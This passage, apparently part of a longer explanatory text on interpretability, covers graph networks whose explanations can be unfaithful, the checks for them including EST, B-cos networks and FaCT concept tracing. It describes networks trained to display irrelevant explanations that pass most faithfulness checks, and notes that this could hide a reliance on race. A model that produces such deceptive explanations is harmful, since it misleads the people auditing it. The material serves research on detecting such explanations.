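A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Many self-explaining graph networks have the same two parts as the review classifier. One part extracts a small piece of the graph as the explanation, and the other predicts the label from that piece.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that five such designs can make the best possible predictions while showing explanations that have nothing to do with the task. In its example, each graph has red and blue nodes and is labelled positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then shows the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red and the green node otherwise.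 The classifier predicts the label from the colour of the node it is shown. A user would conclude that green and violet matter, although both appear in every graph.

To show that real networks can do this, Azzolin and colleagues trained several of them to display irrelevant nodes chosen in advance. One network, GSAT, learned to explain its labels for film reviews by highlighting a comma or a full stop, and its accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%. On digits converted into graphs, it highlighted background pixels, and its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.8%. In another experiment, networks learned to show explanations close to what people expect while also relying on attributes they didn't show. A company that controls the training could use this to hide its network's dependence on a protected attribute such as race.

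These networks make it possible to test the checks themselves, because a good check should reject nearly all of the planted explanations. The table gives the share that each check rejected for GSAT, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation:

| Check | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Keep only the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
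| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Replace the rest with parts of another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The coloured-node example shows why most checks fail. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, and the network predicts "negative" and shows the green node as its explanation. Deleting the green node disrupts the classifier, so the node seems necessary. If only the green node remains, the extractor counts zero red and zero blue nodes and shows green again, so the label stays the same. Deleting edges has no effect because the network only counts nodes.

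Azzolin and colleagues propose a check called EST, which keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the other nodes and edges. Deleting three red nodes leaves two red and three blue, so the label becomes "positive" even though the green node is still there. This shows that the explanation left out something the network used.

EST can still miss such explanations if it doesn't try the right combination. It can also reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph looks unlike the training data, and it can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that also contains the real reasons.

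Another check is to run the network on its own explanation and see whether it highlights the same parts. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), existing networks often fail this check, mainly because they change their scores for unimportant edges. But an explanation containing only the green node would pass, because a network given only that node highlights it again.

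A low faithfulness score doesn't always mean that an explanation encodes the label. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest piece of a graph that identifies the class has zero faithfulness. For instance, if the task is to detect whether a graph contains a red node and the graph has two, showing one justifies the label, but deleting it leaves the label unchanged.

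Networks can also produce irrelevant explanations that nobody planted. Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks normally but adjusted the settings to favour short explanations, in some cases far shorter than in the original design. One network, SMGNN, highlighted background pixels while classifying 86.8% of digits correctly, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another, DIR, reached an accuracy of 82.5% on film reviews but often highlighted punctuation and common function words.

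The outcome varies between networks and tasks. On film reviews, SMGNN highlighted emotional words, and EST rejected only 4.3% of its explanations. GSAT highlighted every word of each review, which is no help to a reader. EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations because they left no other words to change.

### Making the encoder traceable

Some researchers have redesigned the encoder so that users can trace its calculations back to the pixels. B-cos networks, which *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends to modern image encoders, replace the usual calculation in each layer. A unit with a weight vector w of length 1 outputs

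|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

where x is the unit's input and B is a constant greater than 1. The first factor shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. The layers also have no offsets, which would add amounts that belong to no pixel.

For any image x, the whole network therefore reduces to a single matrix, W(x). The network's output is exactly W(x)x, so every logit is a sum of pixel contributions. If a detector for red wings responded to reeds, its pixel contributions could show this, and nobody would have to guess from an enlarged heat map.

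The contributions still don't say what would happen if a pixel changed, because W(x) depends on the whole image. Take a unit with w = (1, 0) and B = 2:

| Input | w · x | Cosine | Output | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 and 0 |

The second number contributes nothing to the sum in either case, yet removing it raises the output from 1.8 to 3. It acts like the hidden switch in the coin example. The sum is exact, but it leaves out an input that helped set the weights, just as SENN's formula doesn't explain its relevance scores.

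The strongest B-cos networks classify more than 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert existing networks into B-cos networks, so developers don't have to train them from scratch. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) does the same for large general-purpose image transformers. Its method scored 20.7 to 26.7 points higher than the baseline on a test of whether explanations point to the right place.

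A B-cos explanation shows where the evidence is, but not which concepts the network found there. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds concepts by inserting a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained B-cos network. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 can be active at each position in the image. It rebuilds the network's internal vectors at that point from these concepts, and the later layers receive only the rebuilt version. Unlike Steerling, FaCT has no residual to carry information that the concepts fail to capture.

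Because the autoencoder's encoding step also has no offsets, users can trace each concept in both directions:

logit = sum of the concepts' contributions

concept's activation = sum of the pixels' contributions

In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". In another, FaCT mistakes basketball for volleyball, and the traces show that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs support both labels.

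FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the logit fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other importance measures. This supports using the contributions to rank concepts, even though deleting a concept can change the weights of those that remain.

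In a user study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the B-cos network's own channels. They rated early-layer concepts about 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale when they could see which pixels had activated the concept. The published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without this information, so part of the rise may be chance, because unusually low ratings tend to rise when other people rate the same concepts again.

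FaCT doesn't name its concepts. People have to infer their meaning from example images, as with SENN, or use a separate labelling program. One such program labelled two of the concepts in the basketball photograph "balls" and "jerseys", but it labelled another "flexible", even after Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had chosen the best of its top three labels. At one layer, they found a small group of concepts that contribute to every decision, and deleting a few of these sharply reduced accuracy.
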